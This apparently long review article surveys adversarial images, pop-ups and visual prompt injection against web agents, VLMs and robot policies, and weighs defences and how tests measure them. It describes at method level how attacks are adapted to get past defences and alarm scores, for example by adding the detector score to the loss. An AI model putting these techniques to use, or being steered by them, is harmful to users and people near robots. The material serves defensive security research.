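*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that optimised text, unlike images, could transfer between the same Prismatic VLMs. There was some sign that transfer was stronger between VLMs with the same language model. These models can therefore share weaknesses even when images don't transfer between them.

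Pang and colleagues' results suggest that the projector matters even for untargeted attacks. Their attack on the tile vectors doesn't use the language model, yet it lowered OpenVLA's task success to 35.5%, nearly as far as the joint attack did (33.2%). Their adapted version of EDPA, which they say in effect disturbs the encoder's output before the projector, lowered task success only to 46.2%, barely below the rate with noise. The objectives of the tile-vector attack and EDPA differ in other ways too, so the projector may not explain the whole gap.

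Fine-tuning weakens the link further. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes in its threat model that attacks made on a public encoder still work after fine-tuning. Among robot policies, this assumption holds to some extent for OpenVLA but hardly at all for π0 and π0.5. An attacker may be able to compensate for fine-tuning. According to *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), ordinary image attacks on a base VLM rarely worked on its fine-tuned versions, but an attack that combined adversarial text with images designed to withstand likely changes in the encoder succeeded in more than 86.5% of cases.

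A direct test for robots would train several policies on the same demonstrations, changing only the encoder in some and only the language model in others, and keep the encoder frozen in half of them. Researchers could then run patches made on each public encoder against all the policies, along with random patches of the same size. Recording which runs failed together would give a value of β for an attack, which none of these studies provides.

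## Defences and what they cost

A defence against adversarial images can change the encoder, the image before it reaches the encoder, or the system around the model. Published tests usually measure how far the attack's success rate falls. That figure means little unless the reader also knows how many ordinary tasks the system still completes with the defence on, and whether the experimenters redesigned the attack to get round the defence.

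### Why a fixed attack is a weak test

In many tests, the experimenters prepare images against the undefended system, switch on the defence and count how many images still work. An attacker who knew about the defence would prepare new ones. Write S(δ, D) for the success rate of a perturbation δ against a system with defence D, and δ₀ for the perturbation prepared without D. Then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} S(\delta,D)\ \ge\ S(\delta_0,D)$$

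because δ₀ is one of the perturbations the attacker could choose. A test with δ₀ therefore gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

In the linear-score example from the section on embeddings, a perturbation of 16/255 per pixel moved the score by 24.3. Suppose a defence replaces each block of 4 by 4 pixels with its average, leaving 9,408 values in place of 150,528. If the old pattern's signs vary at random within each block, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.016. But an attacker who knows about the averaging can prevent this cancellation by giving all 16 pixels in a block the same sign. The score then moves by (16/255)√9,408, or about 6.1, which is nearly 400 times as far as with the old pattern.

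Attackers can adapt to other defences too. If the defence alters the image at random, the attacker can optimise the average result over many random alterations. If it uses an operation without a usable gradient, the attacker can train a small network to imitate it, as the WebInject attack did with monitor colours. If it computes an alarm score, the attacker can add that score to the loss and look for images that mislead the model without raising the alarm. Any of these changes may fail, but a failed search doesn't prove that no successful image exists.

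*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences against deceptive content that is visible on a web page, including 10 for agents that click at screen coordinates and 11 for agents that work through the browser. The defences remained vulnerable to attacks adapted to them, and successful attacks also worked on other agents without further optimisation. The benchmark doesn't measure how well these defences cope with small pixel changes, because its attacks don't use them.

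The evaluator that Wu and colleagues added to their shopping agent lowered the pixel attack's success rate when given clean captions but raised it when given the false one. Most of the difference came from second attempts, which added 7 percentage points to the success rate with the clean evaluator and about 15 with the attacked one. The attack succeeded in 8% of trials even when only the evaluator received the false caption. A developer who tested the evaluator only with clean captions would have concluded that it made the agent safer.

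### Training the encoder to ignore perturbations

Since nothing in CLIP's training keeps the embeddings of almost identical images close together, an obvious remedy is to add that requirement afterwards. The best-known example is Robust CLIP, by Schlarmann and colleagues, which uses a training method called FARE. Let E_orig be the public encoder, which stays fixed, and E a copy that the defender trains. The aim is

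$$\min_E\ \mathbb{E}_x\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \big\|E(x+\delta)-E_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

At each step, the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that moves the current encoder's output furthest, and training then updates the encoder to reduce that movement. The method needs no labels or captions. Because the target is the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, a developer can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) classes Robust CLIP as safety fine-tuning that deals with one kind of input at a time.

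Xu and colleagues apply much the same idea to a robot policy, but with patches. If v is a camera image and v ⊕ δ the same image with a patch, their encoder minimises

$$\alpha\,\big\|E(v)-E_{\text{orig}}(v)\big\|_2^2+(1-\alpha)\,\big\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_{\text{orig}}(v)\big\|_2^2$$

The first term preserves the encoder's behaviour on clean images, and the second trains it to produce the same vectors when a patch is present as it does for the clean image. The two terms had equal weight in the main tests. Xu and colleagues train on every intermediate version of an EDPA patch as well as the finished one, and regularly restart the patch from random noise so that the encoder learns to ignore more than one pattern.

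They tested the result on OpenVLA. The table gives average failure rates over LIBERO's four suites.

| Condition | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |

The fine-tuned encoder almost completely removes the harm done by a random patch. This is useful even without an attacker, since stickers and other odd objects can turn up in front of robots. The encoder protects much less against optimised patches, and least against UADA, which uses gradients from the whole policy and was not used in the encoder's training.

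The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With an EDPA patch in view, the robot failed in 39.4% of runs on the spatial suite and 91.2% on the long tasks. The long tasks are harder even without a patch, but that explains only part of the difference. The robot kept about three-quarters of its clean success rate on the spatial suite and about a sixth on the long tasks. This may be because a longer task gives the remaining errors more chances to cause a failure.

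On clean images, failures rose by about 1.5 percentage points on average, but the change varied by task suite. Failures rose from 12.0% to 17.3% on the object suite and fell from 26.9% to 22.8% on the goal suite. A robot that mainly has to tell objects apart might therefore see a larger rise in failures than the average suggests. The training may cause some of these extra failures because, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, a patch sometimes covers an important object in the training images. The second term then trains the encoder to represent an object, such as a bowl, that is hidden in the image.

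Xu and colleagues don't say whether they prepared new patches against the fine-tuned encoder for these tests, though during training each new patch did target the current encoder. If the test patches were made against the original encoder, the 65.8% is only a lower limit for EDPA. A new UADA patch could also exploit weaknesses in the language model and action head, which the training leaves unchanged.

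*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which adversarial training on one input channel made a model less robust to attacks on its other channels. Xu and colleagues tested their defence only on OpenVLA, which uses one camera, so their results don't show whether this happens in policies with several cameras.

### Compressing, blurring and adding noise

A website or an agent can also process every image before the model receives it, which doesn't require retraining the model. Han and colleagues tested this against WebMirage, their attack on the browser's click. They applied each treatment to all the product images on the page, because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker altered.

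| Treatment | Clean tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| Noise up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Noise up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Blur did not lower the agent's performance on these ordinary tasks, but it left most of the attack's effect in place. JPEG compression reduced the attack more than the weaker noise did, and lowered task performance by almost the same amount. Only the stronger noise brought attack success below half, and it made the agent fail at two of every five ordinary tasks.

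The linear score suggests why noise is a poor remedy. Random changes mostly cancel one another, so they do little to offset an aligned perturbation. Real models are not linear, and strong noise does disturb the attack, but it also disturbs the features the model needs for its ordinary work. This is consistent with both columns falling together.

The measured costs may be somewhat too high, because the test includes only tasks that the agent had completed without an attack. It counts the tasks that a treatment causes the agent to fail, but not the excluded tasks that the treatment would have helped it complete.

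The attack success rates overstate how well the treatments work, because Han and colleagues report no attack re-optimised to withstand them. An attacker could easily include blurring in the optimisation, and could average over random noise. Some transfer attacks already vary cropping, brightness and colour during optimisation, which makes them more effective. Similar changes would probably recover part of WebMirage's lost success, though these tests don't measure how much.

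### Prompts and consistency checks

Agent-level defences leave the image unchanged and try to stop the agent from acting on a misreading. The simplest is a warning in the prompt. Wu and colleagues tested this against their captioner attack on the GPT-4o agent with an external captioner. They separated the untrusted page content from the instructions, then told the model to trust the image where it conflicted with the text and to ignore adversarial instructions. This did not reduce the attack's success. Telling the model to stop at once when it noticed a conflict did not help either.

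Newer models may respond better to such prompts. *MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on forged interface elements, such as fake system alerts. A prompt that put safety first lowered the attack success rate, but not to zero. These attacks are visible and readable, so a warning can describe what to look for. It is harder to warn a model about an image that it misperceives.

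Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o paraphrase the page's text before the agent read it, hoping that rewording would break messages written to distract the model. The attack success rate fell from 31% to 27.5%, a difference of 7 tasks in 200, or about one standard error. Paraphrasing preserves meaning, so it should leave intact a false statement that a jet ski costs $500.

The paper's most effective defence was an explicit consistency check. The agent asks GPT-4o to describe each picture on the page separately, and replaces the existing caption if the description conflicts with it. This reduced the captioner attack's success rate to nearly zero, but it requires an extra GPT-4o call for every picture, as many as having GPT-4o write all the captions.

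An attacker who knows about the check can attack GPT-4o's descriptions instead. Wu and colleagues' CLIP attack put the attacker's message into 38% of those descriptions, so they give 38% as an upper bound on its success against an agent that uses the check. They didn't run the attack against the full defence, and the bound would not hold for a stronger attack on GPT-4o.

When Han and colleagues added the same kind of check against WebMirage, attack success fell only from 91.9% to 90.5%, while the agent completed 92.5% of its clean tasks. SeeAct and WebVoyager have no outside captioner whose false text the check could correct. WebMirage also makes the model prefer one suitable guitar to another, which doesn't require the model to describe the picture wrongly. WebSentinel, which detects malicious instructions in web page text, did little better. The attack still succeeded 86.5% of the time,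 and the agent completed 98.6% of its clean tasks.

### Checking actions before they happen

A safeguard can also judge an agent's actions without considering how the agent chose them. WebGuard assesses the risk of each proposed action before the browser carries it out. In Han and colleagues' tests, the agent completed all the clean tasks with WebGuard in place, but WebMirage's success rate stayed at 91.9%.

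A click on one suitable guitar instead of another is not a dangerous action, so such a check has no grounds to stop it.

Han and colleagues tested an automatic check. A person asked to confirm a purchase might do better, though that probably depends on what the confirmation shows. If it shows only the chosen item and its price, the buyer cannot tell that the agent passed over a better offer. A list of the rejected items might reveal this. Confirmation should be more useful against attacks that cause an obviously unrelated action, such as an upvote during a shopping task or a program that opens a pornographic website. These are inferences from how the attacks work, as neither web study measured how people respond to confirmation requests.

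### Random labels

Han and colleagues also designed a defence specifically against WebMirage. It replaces the usual short labels of page elements with new six-character ones, such as "D7F3C9", each time the agent makes a choice. The browser's software receives the same labels, so it can still find the right element. There are more than 16 million possible labels, so a fixed image cannot steer the agent towards all of them.

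They ran the defence on 630 retail tasks with SeeAct.

| Model | Attack success, ordinary labels | Attack success, random labels | Clean tasks completed, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 92.5% | 11.8% | 10.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 90.0% | 13.4% | 16.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | 93.8% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Phi-3 Vision | 94.3% | 17.7% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 98.2% | 10.2% | 17.5% |
| Average | 93.8% | 11.7% | 15.9% |

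With random labels, the agents completed only 15.9% of the tasks that they had all completed before (last column). Agents that fail at their own tasks will also rarely carry out the attacker's, so the fall from 93.8% to 11.7% is less impressive than it looks. On two of the five models, the agents clicked the attacker's item under attack more often than they made the correct choice on clean pages.

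Dividing attack success by clean performance roughly allows for this. The ratio was 0.94 with ordinary labels and 0.74 with random ones. The two rates count different outcomes, so the ratio is only a guide, but it suggests that most of the apparent protection comes from the agent getting worse at its tasks.

Han and colleagues call this defence adaptive because they tailored it to their attack, but they did not then modify the attack to get around it. They suggest that training models to use random labels might restore clean performance, and say it is an open question whether the protection would survive. One reason to doubt it is that WebMirage's pictures already work with labels that change from page to page. A model that could copy any label accurately might copy the label of the attacker's item just as well.

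### Training web agents against an opponent

Developers can also train the agent itself on attacks. *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-stage method for agents that use both screenshots and accessibility trees. The attacker injects content into the page's code, which changes both the screenshot and the tree, so each seems to confirm the other. On MiniWob++, a set of small web tasks, Liu and colleagues found attacks with a visual component worked far better than attacks with text alone.

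The consistency checks above, in which an agent compares its screenshot with the accessibility tree, will find no conflict if the attacker has put the same false information into both. According to a summary by the OSU NLP Group, the training substantially reduced the risk from attacks and made the agent more efficient on MiniWob++ tasks outside its training set. That would make it an exception to the usual trade-off between safety and usefulness.

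*AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains a web agent against an attacker that adapts. One model writes tasks, a second requests one injected instruction per run, and the agent tries to complete the task anyway. The training takes place inside a world model, which simulates how web pages respond. In the later phase, the attacker and the agent take turns learning, and the agent also practises on clean tasks and on attacks from earlier rounds. Without the old attacks, the agent might forget one defence while learning the next.

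The agent's completion rate against Kimi-K3, a strong model not used in training, rose from 23.00% to 30.72%. This is a useful improvement, but the agent still failed at more than two-thirds of its tasks.

Both methods train agents against injected page content. A perturbed product photo contains no instruction that an agent could learn to distrust, and it changes the encoder's output before the agent starts reasoning. Training on injected content may make an agent more cautious in general, but the agent would still need to be tested with perturbed images.

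### Comparing what a robot sees with where its arm is

Sensors in a robot's joints measure the arm's position, a sense known as proprioception, and a patch on the table cannot alter these measurements. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* uses them to check the vision encoder. The method, VPC, is based on the observation that transferable patches tend either to create a false robot arm in the encoder's output or to suppress the real one.

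VPC first calculates where the arm should appear in the image from the joint positions, the robot's shape and the known camera position. It then looks for the arm in the encoder's tile vectors. The researchers use clean training images to estimate what vectors from robot tiles and background tiles normally look like. For each tile in a new image, VPC measures the vector's distance to both groups, adjusted for how widely each group varies. Tiles that fit the robot group much better than the background group receive a high weight π_k, and the weights across the image add up to 1.

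If p_k is the position of tile k and R the set of tiles where the arm should be, the alarm score is

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\,\min_{j\in R}\|p_k-p_j\|_2^2}$$

A tile on the real arm adds nothing to the score. If a patch draws a tenth of the total weight to a place eight tiles away and the rest stays on the arm, the score is √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5 tiles.

When the score exceeds a threshold, VPC uses gradients to find the tiles that contribute most to it, excluding those where the arm should be. It stops the encoder from attending to those high-contributing tiles, recalculates the score, and repeats the process until the score is low enough or VPC reaches a set limit. The policy then acts on the remaining tiles. The method needs no retraining and no examples of attacks.

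The researchers tested it on OpenVLA and π0 in LIBERO, with 100 runs per suite. The table gives average task success. The "phantom robot" is a picture of an arm added to the scene.

| Condition | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, VPC | π0, no defence | π0, VPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| UADA | 0.0% | 64.3% | – | – |
| EDPA | 0.3% | 62.0% | 81.5% | 92.3% |
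| UPA-RFAS | 0.0% | 63.0% | 76.3% | 91.5% |
| VLA-Hijack | 2.0% | 62.3% | 21.3% | 89.3% |
| Phantom robot | 4.0% | 60.3% | 45.3% | 83.0% |

These results are much better than the fine-tuned encoder's, with no visible drop in performance on clean tasks. The two studies used different patches and had different clean success rates, so the exact margin means little. With a threshold chosen on clean images and random patches, VPC caught 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, and falsely flagged only 1.7% and 0.9% of clean frames.

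VPC also worked on a real WidowX arm that had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a UPA patch, and 16 of 20 with the patch and VPC. The improvement from 5 to 16 is very unlikely to be chance. The study includes no real-robot result for VPC without a patch, so the evidence that VPC doesn't lower the success rate in that case comes from simulation.

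The defence needs accurate camera calibration for as long as it is in use. When the researchers turned the simulated camera by 5 degrees without updating its recorded position, the score separated the shifted views from normal ones quite well. They present this as a way to detect a knocked camera, but it also means that a knocked camera may trigger the defence when there is no attacker. Changes in lighting and background caused much less trouble.

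### An attacker who knows about the joint sensors

Unlike most of the defences above, VPC was tested against attacks redesigned to evade it. The researchers modified UADA in two ways. One version penalised changes to the vectors of the real arm's tiles. The other added the alarm score itself:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{UADA}}+\lambda D$$

With a small λ, the patch still made the robot fail but set off the alarm. Raising λ made the patch harder to detect, but it then did little more harm than random noise. The first version showed a similar trade-off. This is good evidence that UADA depends on disturbing the encoder's representation of the arm, and that VPC therefore checks for something the attack can't easily do without.

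The tests cover only one attack, one policy and one LIBERO suite. They do not include an adapted version of VLA-Hijack, the strongest attack on π0 here. An attacker might place the false arm close to the real one, where each misplaced tile adds less to the score. For ordinary patches on π0, detection was somewhat weaker at short distances, though still good.

The researchers acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that VPC would not raise an alarm if an attack changed how the policy sees an object but left its view of the arm intact. A patch that makes the policy mistake a knife for a carrot would be an example. They argue that such attacks need more knowledge of the task and transfer less well, which fits the results on redirecting robots. That offers little protection where the attacker knows the task, as on a production line that repeats the same job all day. The defence also depends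 on the joint readings being genuine, which is a reasonable assumption against a printed patch but not against an intruder who controls the robot's computer.

### Certified masking and independent limits

A certified defence aims to prove that no attack within stated limits can succeed. *CertVLA* (2026) does this for robot policies by masking parts of the image. If an adversarial patch has a known maximum size, the defender can choose a set of masks so that at least one covers the patch wherever it lies. The policy's output for that masked image can't depend on the patch.

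For a classifier, the defender can mask different parts of an image and check whether every masked version gets the same label. Robot movements are continuous, so two predictions will almost never match exactly. CertVLA uses clean data to define how much variation is normal. Whenever it certifies an output, the chosen actions are within that range of a prediction made from an image in which a mask hides the attack. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the masks, which testing against a finite list of attacks cannot establish.

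CertVLA's guarantee covers only attacks within the assumed size, and only the outputs it certifies. The prediction made with the attack erased can still be wrong, for instance if the mask also hides the bowl. The policy also has to run many times for each decision, which requires substantial computation, according to the VPC study. At OpenVLA's usual speed, processing ten masked copies one after another would take about 1.7 seconds.

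VPC and the fine-tuned encoder are both meant to restore the robot's ability to do its task. Neither study tests a separate controller that limits the arm's speed, force or range of movement regardless of the policy's output. Such a controller wouldn't need to recognise a patch, and it could prevent some collisions even if every visual defence failed. It would not stop the arm from picking up the wrong object within those limits.

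## What the experiments show about deployed agents

An altered picture causes harm only if an agent in use encounters it, the picture misleads the agent's model, the agent acts on the error, and nobody stops or reverses the action in time. Call these events E, M, A and H. The probability of harm is then

$$P(\text{harm})=P(E)\;P(M\mid E)\;P(A\mid E,M)\;P(H\mid E,M,A)$$

Suppose an agent opens a page with an adversarial image on 10% of its shopping trips, the image misleads it 60% of the time, half of these errors end in a wrong purchase, and the user cancels one wrong purchase in five. The chance that a trip ends in a wrong purchase the user doesn't cancel is then 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 2.4%. That is a small risk for one shopper, but over 10,000 trips the attacker would gain about 240 sales. Most experiments set the first factor to 1 by putting the image in front of the agent, and tests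 on commercial models usually measure only the second factor, how often the image misleads the model.

### Subtle images and commercial models in 2026

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested subtly altered images on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method, VISTA, uses public encoders, as FOA-Attack does, to make a model describe a picture as if it were a chosen target. It has a new way of choosing where to alter the picture. The attacker covers parts of the picture, asks a VLM to describe the rest, and concentrates the changes in the areas that affect the description most when covered. The VLM can be an open model or the victim itself. The table shows success rates on 100 image pairs.

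| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, no queries to the victim | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, 121 queries to the victim per image | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The differences on GPT-5 and Gemini are small enough to be chance, but the difference on Claude Sonnet 4.6 is not. Claude would have seemed fairly resistant if tested with only the two older attacks. A model's resistance to known attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

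The criterion for success is lenient. It requires a similarity score of only 0.3, compared with more than 0.5 in Jia and colleagues' tests. When the attacker did not query the victim model, all three of the target's keywords appeared in only 10% to 19% of descriptions. The models also only had to describe a single picture.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) comes a little closer to testing a decision. It alters images of exam questions so that an AI assistant gives a chosen wrong answer, which could help teachers detect cheating. In one test, GPT-5.4 Nano switched to the chosen answer on 13 questions that it had previously answered correctly. The Nano models were easier to steer than larger related models, which could matter for developers who build agents on small models to save money.

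Two other studies attack whole agents but provide little evidence about closed models. *AgentHijack* (2026) places a visible patch on a web page and checks whether a computer-using agent carries out a harmful action. In its main experiments, the attacker prepares each patch on the same model the agent uses. *MIRAGE* (2026) hides its changes in small regions such as advertisement slots, and describes its transfer to black-box models as "inherently limited" because it prioritizes making the changes hard to notice. Neither therefore replaces Wu and colleagues' 2024 tests as evidence of completed actions on a closed model.

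The evidence on robots comes from research policies run in simulators and on laboratory arms. Han and colleagues designed DURA partly for closed robot systems, whose weights an attacker cannot get, but tested it on two open policies, OpenVLA and π0-FAST. Anyone can download these and query them freely, but the owner of a commercial robot is unlikely to allow a stranger the many queries that DURA needs.

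### What developers' prompt-injection scores measure

Developers publish security tests of their current agents, mostly for prompt injection. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that resistance to prompt injection improved more than anything else in its agent safety tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports success rates of about 3% to 4% against GPT-5.6 for instructions hidden in web pages, emails and other material.

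The table sets these scores beside the results of IAU-FOA, the image attack that other researchers ran on the same models in August 2026.

| Model | Agent follows injected instructions | Model describes an altered picture as the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 75.6% |

The first column counts agents that obeyed an instruction from the wrong source, and the second counts wrong descriptions, which need not lead to any action. A developer can train a model to ignore instructions on web pages, but an altered photo contains no instructions, so the model may choose the wrong planter while following its user's request. Neither set of tests measures how often altered pictures changed these agents' actions, which would be a useful third column.

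A prompt-injection test also measures resistance only to the kinds of attack it includes. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines injection techniques known to work, allowing it 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed against 8.0% of the attacks without added safeguards and 1.4% with them. An attacker limited to known techniques does not search for pixels that shift an embedding, so a low score does not rule out a high success rate for such a search.

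Resistance to prompt injection should still help against images that make a captioner write instructions. It probably helps less against false descriptions. In Wu and colleagues' tests, these misled GPT-4o far more often than planted commands did.

Even for injected text, a score applies only to the kind of agent tested. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time on a system with a graphical interface and no safeguards. Resistance to jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers, is a separate property. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that comparison doesn't measure how Astra handles a perturbed product photo.

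### Why an attacker might prefer a pop-up

An attacker who can put visible content on a page may not need to optimise any pixels. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2025) added pop-ups to VisualWebArena and OSWorld, a test environment for desktop tasks. On average, clicks on the pop-ups made up 92.7% of the attacked agents' actions in OSWorld and 73.1% in VisualWebArena. The agents used five models from 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

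These figures come from conditions that strongly favour the attacker. Each pop-up summarised the user's request and named the exact place to click. Clicks had no effect in the test environment, which showed a pop-up at every step where there was room, so each repeated click added to the total.

In further tests on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, agents clicked the pop-ups much less often when the attacker had to guess the user's request from the screen. The share of clicks fell from 93% to 54% for OSWorld agents that used plain screenshots, from 92% to 34% for those that used screenshots with numbered boxes, and from 62% to 8% in VisualWebArena. Agents clicked blank pop-ups in at most 3.7% of actions, so the text accounted for nearly all of the effect.

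Newer results vary widely. In *WAREX* (2025), the best of three agents clicked a malicious pop-up 87% of the time. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 strongly resisted pop-ups and banners, while GPT-4o often clicked them. But GPT-5.1 consistently missed changed prices and redirects to another site, and it continued to checkout despite abnormal prices. A model that has learned to avoid pop-ups can therefore still be vulnerable to other visible tricks.

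People also fall for some of these tricks. In *SusBench* (2025), which tests responses to manipulative page designs, most failures to avoid pop-up advertisements were by humans and by agents that used only screenshots. Agents that also received the page's code did much better, perhaps because they could find a close button that was hard to see. The screenshot-only agents did better on advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, avoiding them almost 40 percentage points more often than some of the agents that read the code.

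The November 2026 study *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* tested agents with pop-ups that looked like routine notices, such as a message about an expired session. Each pop-up had a button whose harmful destination appeared only in the page's code. The attack's final step was for the agent to download a file, type into a fake login page or grant a permission. Without a defence, agents built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B took that step in 89.3% of runs when they received a list of page elements, and in 92.0% when they worked from screenshots alone.

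The design of the pages may have raised these rates. Each pop-up had a single button, and the website behind it was only a screenshot, so the agent had few useful alternatives. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) criticises earlier tests for using pop-ups that agents often could not dismiss. Its own pop-ups respond to what is on the screen and let the agent accept or reject the claim.

Visible deception also seems to transfer much better between models. Pages selected with Qwen3-VL-8B made agents built on two other models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, complete the harmful step in 84% to 95% of runs on average. WebMirage's images never reached a 25% success rate on unrelated models. This may be partly because a login prompt means the same thing to every model that can read it, whereas the effect of a perturbation depends on how a particular model processes pixels.

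Visible attacks can be cheap as well. *ConArtist* (2026), which automates prompt injection in several steps, reports average costs of $0.08 to $4.42 per case on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But its prepared strategies succeeded in only 3.65% of cases when the user's goal changed and 2.78% when the researchers reassigned tasks at random. Attackers who rely on text therefore also benefit from knowing what the user wants.

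Most attackers who can show a pop-up probably have little reason to prepare adversarial pixels. A seller who can upload only a photo has more reason to, as does an attacker who expects moderators or software to remove suspicious text. Jiang and colleagues' tests suggest that even the seller may get most of the benefit from a boastful description. If developers keep making agents more resistant to injected text, attackers may find altered pictures more attractive.

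### Exposure outside the laboratory

Attackers can reach web agents through shops, forums and rental sites, which accept pictures from strangers that agents then process while working for somebody else. An attacker can spend months studying an open model without alerting anyone, then upload one image. *MIRAGE* points out that people increasingly run open models on their own computers, so for those users it is realistic to assume that the attacker has full access to the model's weights. A web agent can spend money with one wrong click, and a robot can break something or injure someone with one wrong movement, before a person has time to react.

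But the strongest results depend on conditions that many deployed systems would not meet. WebMirage achieved its 91.9% with access to the weights of fairly small open models, on tasks that the agents had completed without an attack. Many robot studies use LIBERO, which reuses the same kinds of table, object and camera view. Few trials used real robot arms, and those often lacked a harmless printed patch for comparison. An attacker facing an unknown or heavily fine-tuned model would probably do much worse.

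On this evidence, the most exposed systems are those that run a known open model with few changes and act without asking for confirmation. A home-built shopping agent or a robot that repeats one job with a downloaded policy would fit this description. Researchers have shown convincingly that subtly altered images can cause closed commercial agents to give false descriptions, but it is unknown how often these errors would lead to purchases or other actions.

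Experiments with images that hide readable text have come closer to real products. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* cites two such demonstrations from 2025. The browser company Brave showed that faint text in screenshots could carry instructions to Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant. The security firm Trail of Bits made images whose instructions became visible only after a system shrank the image. Both attacks give the model text that a person doesn't notice, and neither requires targeting an embedding. Both were demonstrations by security researchers, so they don't establish that criminals have used the method.

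Laboratory studies cannot show whether anyone has used optimised pixels against a deployed agent, because researchers keep their attacks away from the public. The pop-up benchmark, for example, used local mock sites, invented passwords and harmless files. Real cases could also be hard to recognise. A buyer who received a suitable guitar would not suspect the photo, and the owner of a robot that dropped a carrot might blame the gripper. Investigators would need the original screenshots or camera frames to test whether a clean copy of the picture led to a different action.

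### What a realistic test would record

A useful test report would state what access the attacker had when preparing the image and, separately, when using it. That access includes any model weights, the number of queries, the pixels the attacker controlled and any knowledge of the user's request. These details can change the result greatly, as in the pop-up study, where it fell from 62% to 8%.

Each attack also needs control images. For a shopping agent, the original photo and a copy with random noise of equal strength would show how often the agent chooses the item without the attack. For a robot, the control would be a harmless print of the same size in the same place, since even an ordinary picture made OpenVLA fail more often in DURA's simulations.

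*AgentHijack* is a good example of how to record outcomes because it reports separate rates for the model's output, the command the agent's code extracts from it, and the computer's final state. A purchase test could similarly record the item in the cart and whether the order went through. A robot test could record the arm's path, speed and force as well as the object it picked up.

Severity needs its own measure because attacks often succeed only partly. The pop-up benchmark distinguishes between reaching the attacker's page, interacting with it and completing the harmful step. With one defence, agents that used screenshots reached the page in 76.7% of the relevant runs but never interacted with it, so the attack's success rate was either 76.7% or zero, depending on whether reaching the page counts as success. For robots, stopping short of a bowl and striking a person's hand would both count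 as task failure, although only the second might injure somebody.

A test should continue after the agent's first wrong action to find out whether the agent recovers. Zhang, Yu and Yang's environment ignored clicks on pop-ups, so their results don't show what would have happened next. In *WAREX*, some agents recognised that a website was fake and tried to leave, but they typically ended up on another wrong site. A test could also record whether the user had a real chance to cancel, and how long a robot took to return to its task after somebody removed the patch.

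Repeated trials matter because small risks accumulate. When Zhang, Yu and Yang warned a GPT-4 Turbo agent about pop-ups at every step, it clicked them in only 5.9% of steps, but it clicked at least once in 32% of tasks. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Testers shouldn't assume that attempts are independent. A single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 had a 17.8% chance of success. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% after eight attempts, but the measured rate reached 78.6% only by the 200th. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed almost every time in others, so testers should report results for each scenario as well as the average.

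A measured attack success rate of zero is also weak evidence when there are few trials. If an attack fails in all n independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. For 129 trials, this limit is 2.3%. Showing that a particular image attack succeeds less than once in 1,000 encounters would take about 3,000 trials without a success, on pages or scenes like those the agent will encounter in use.
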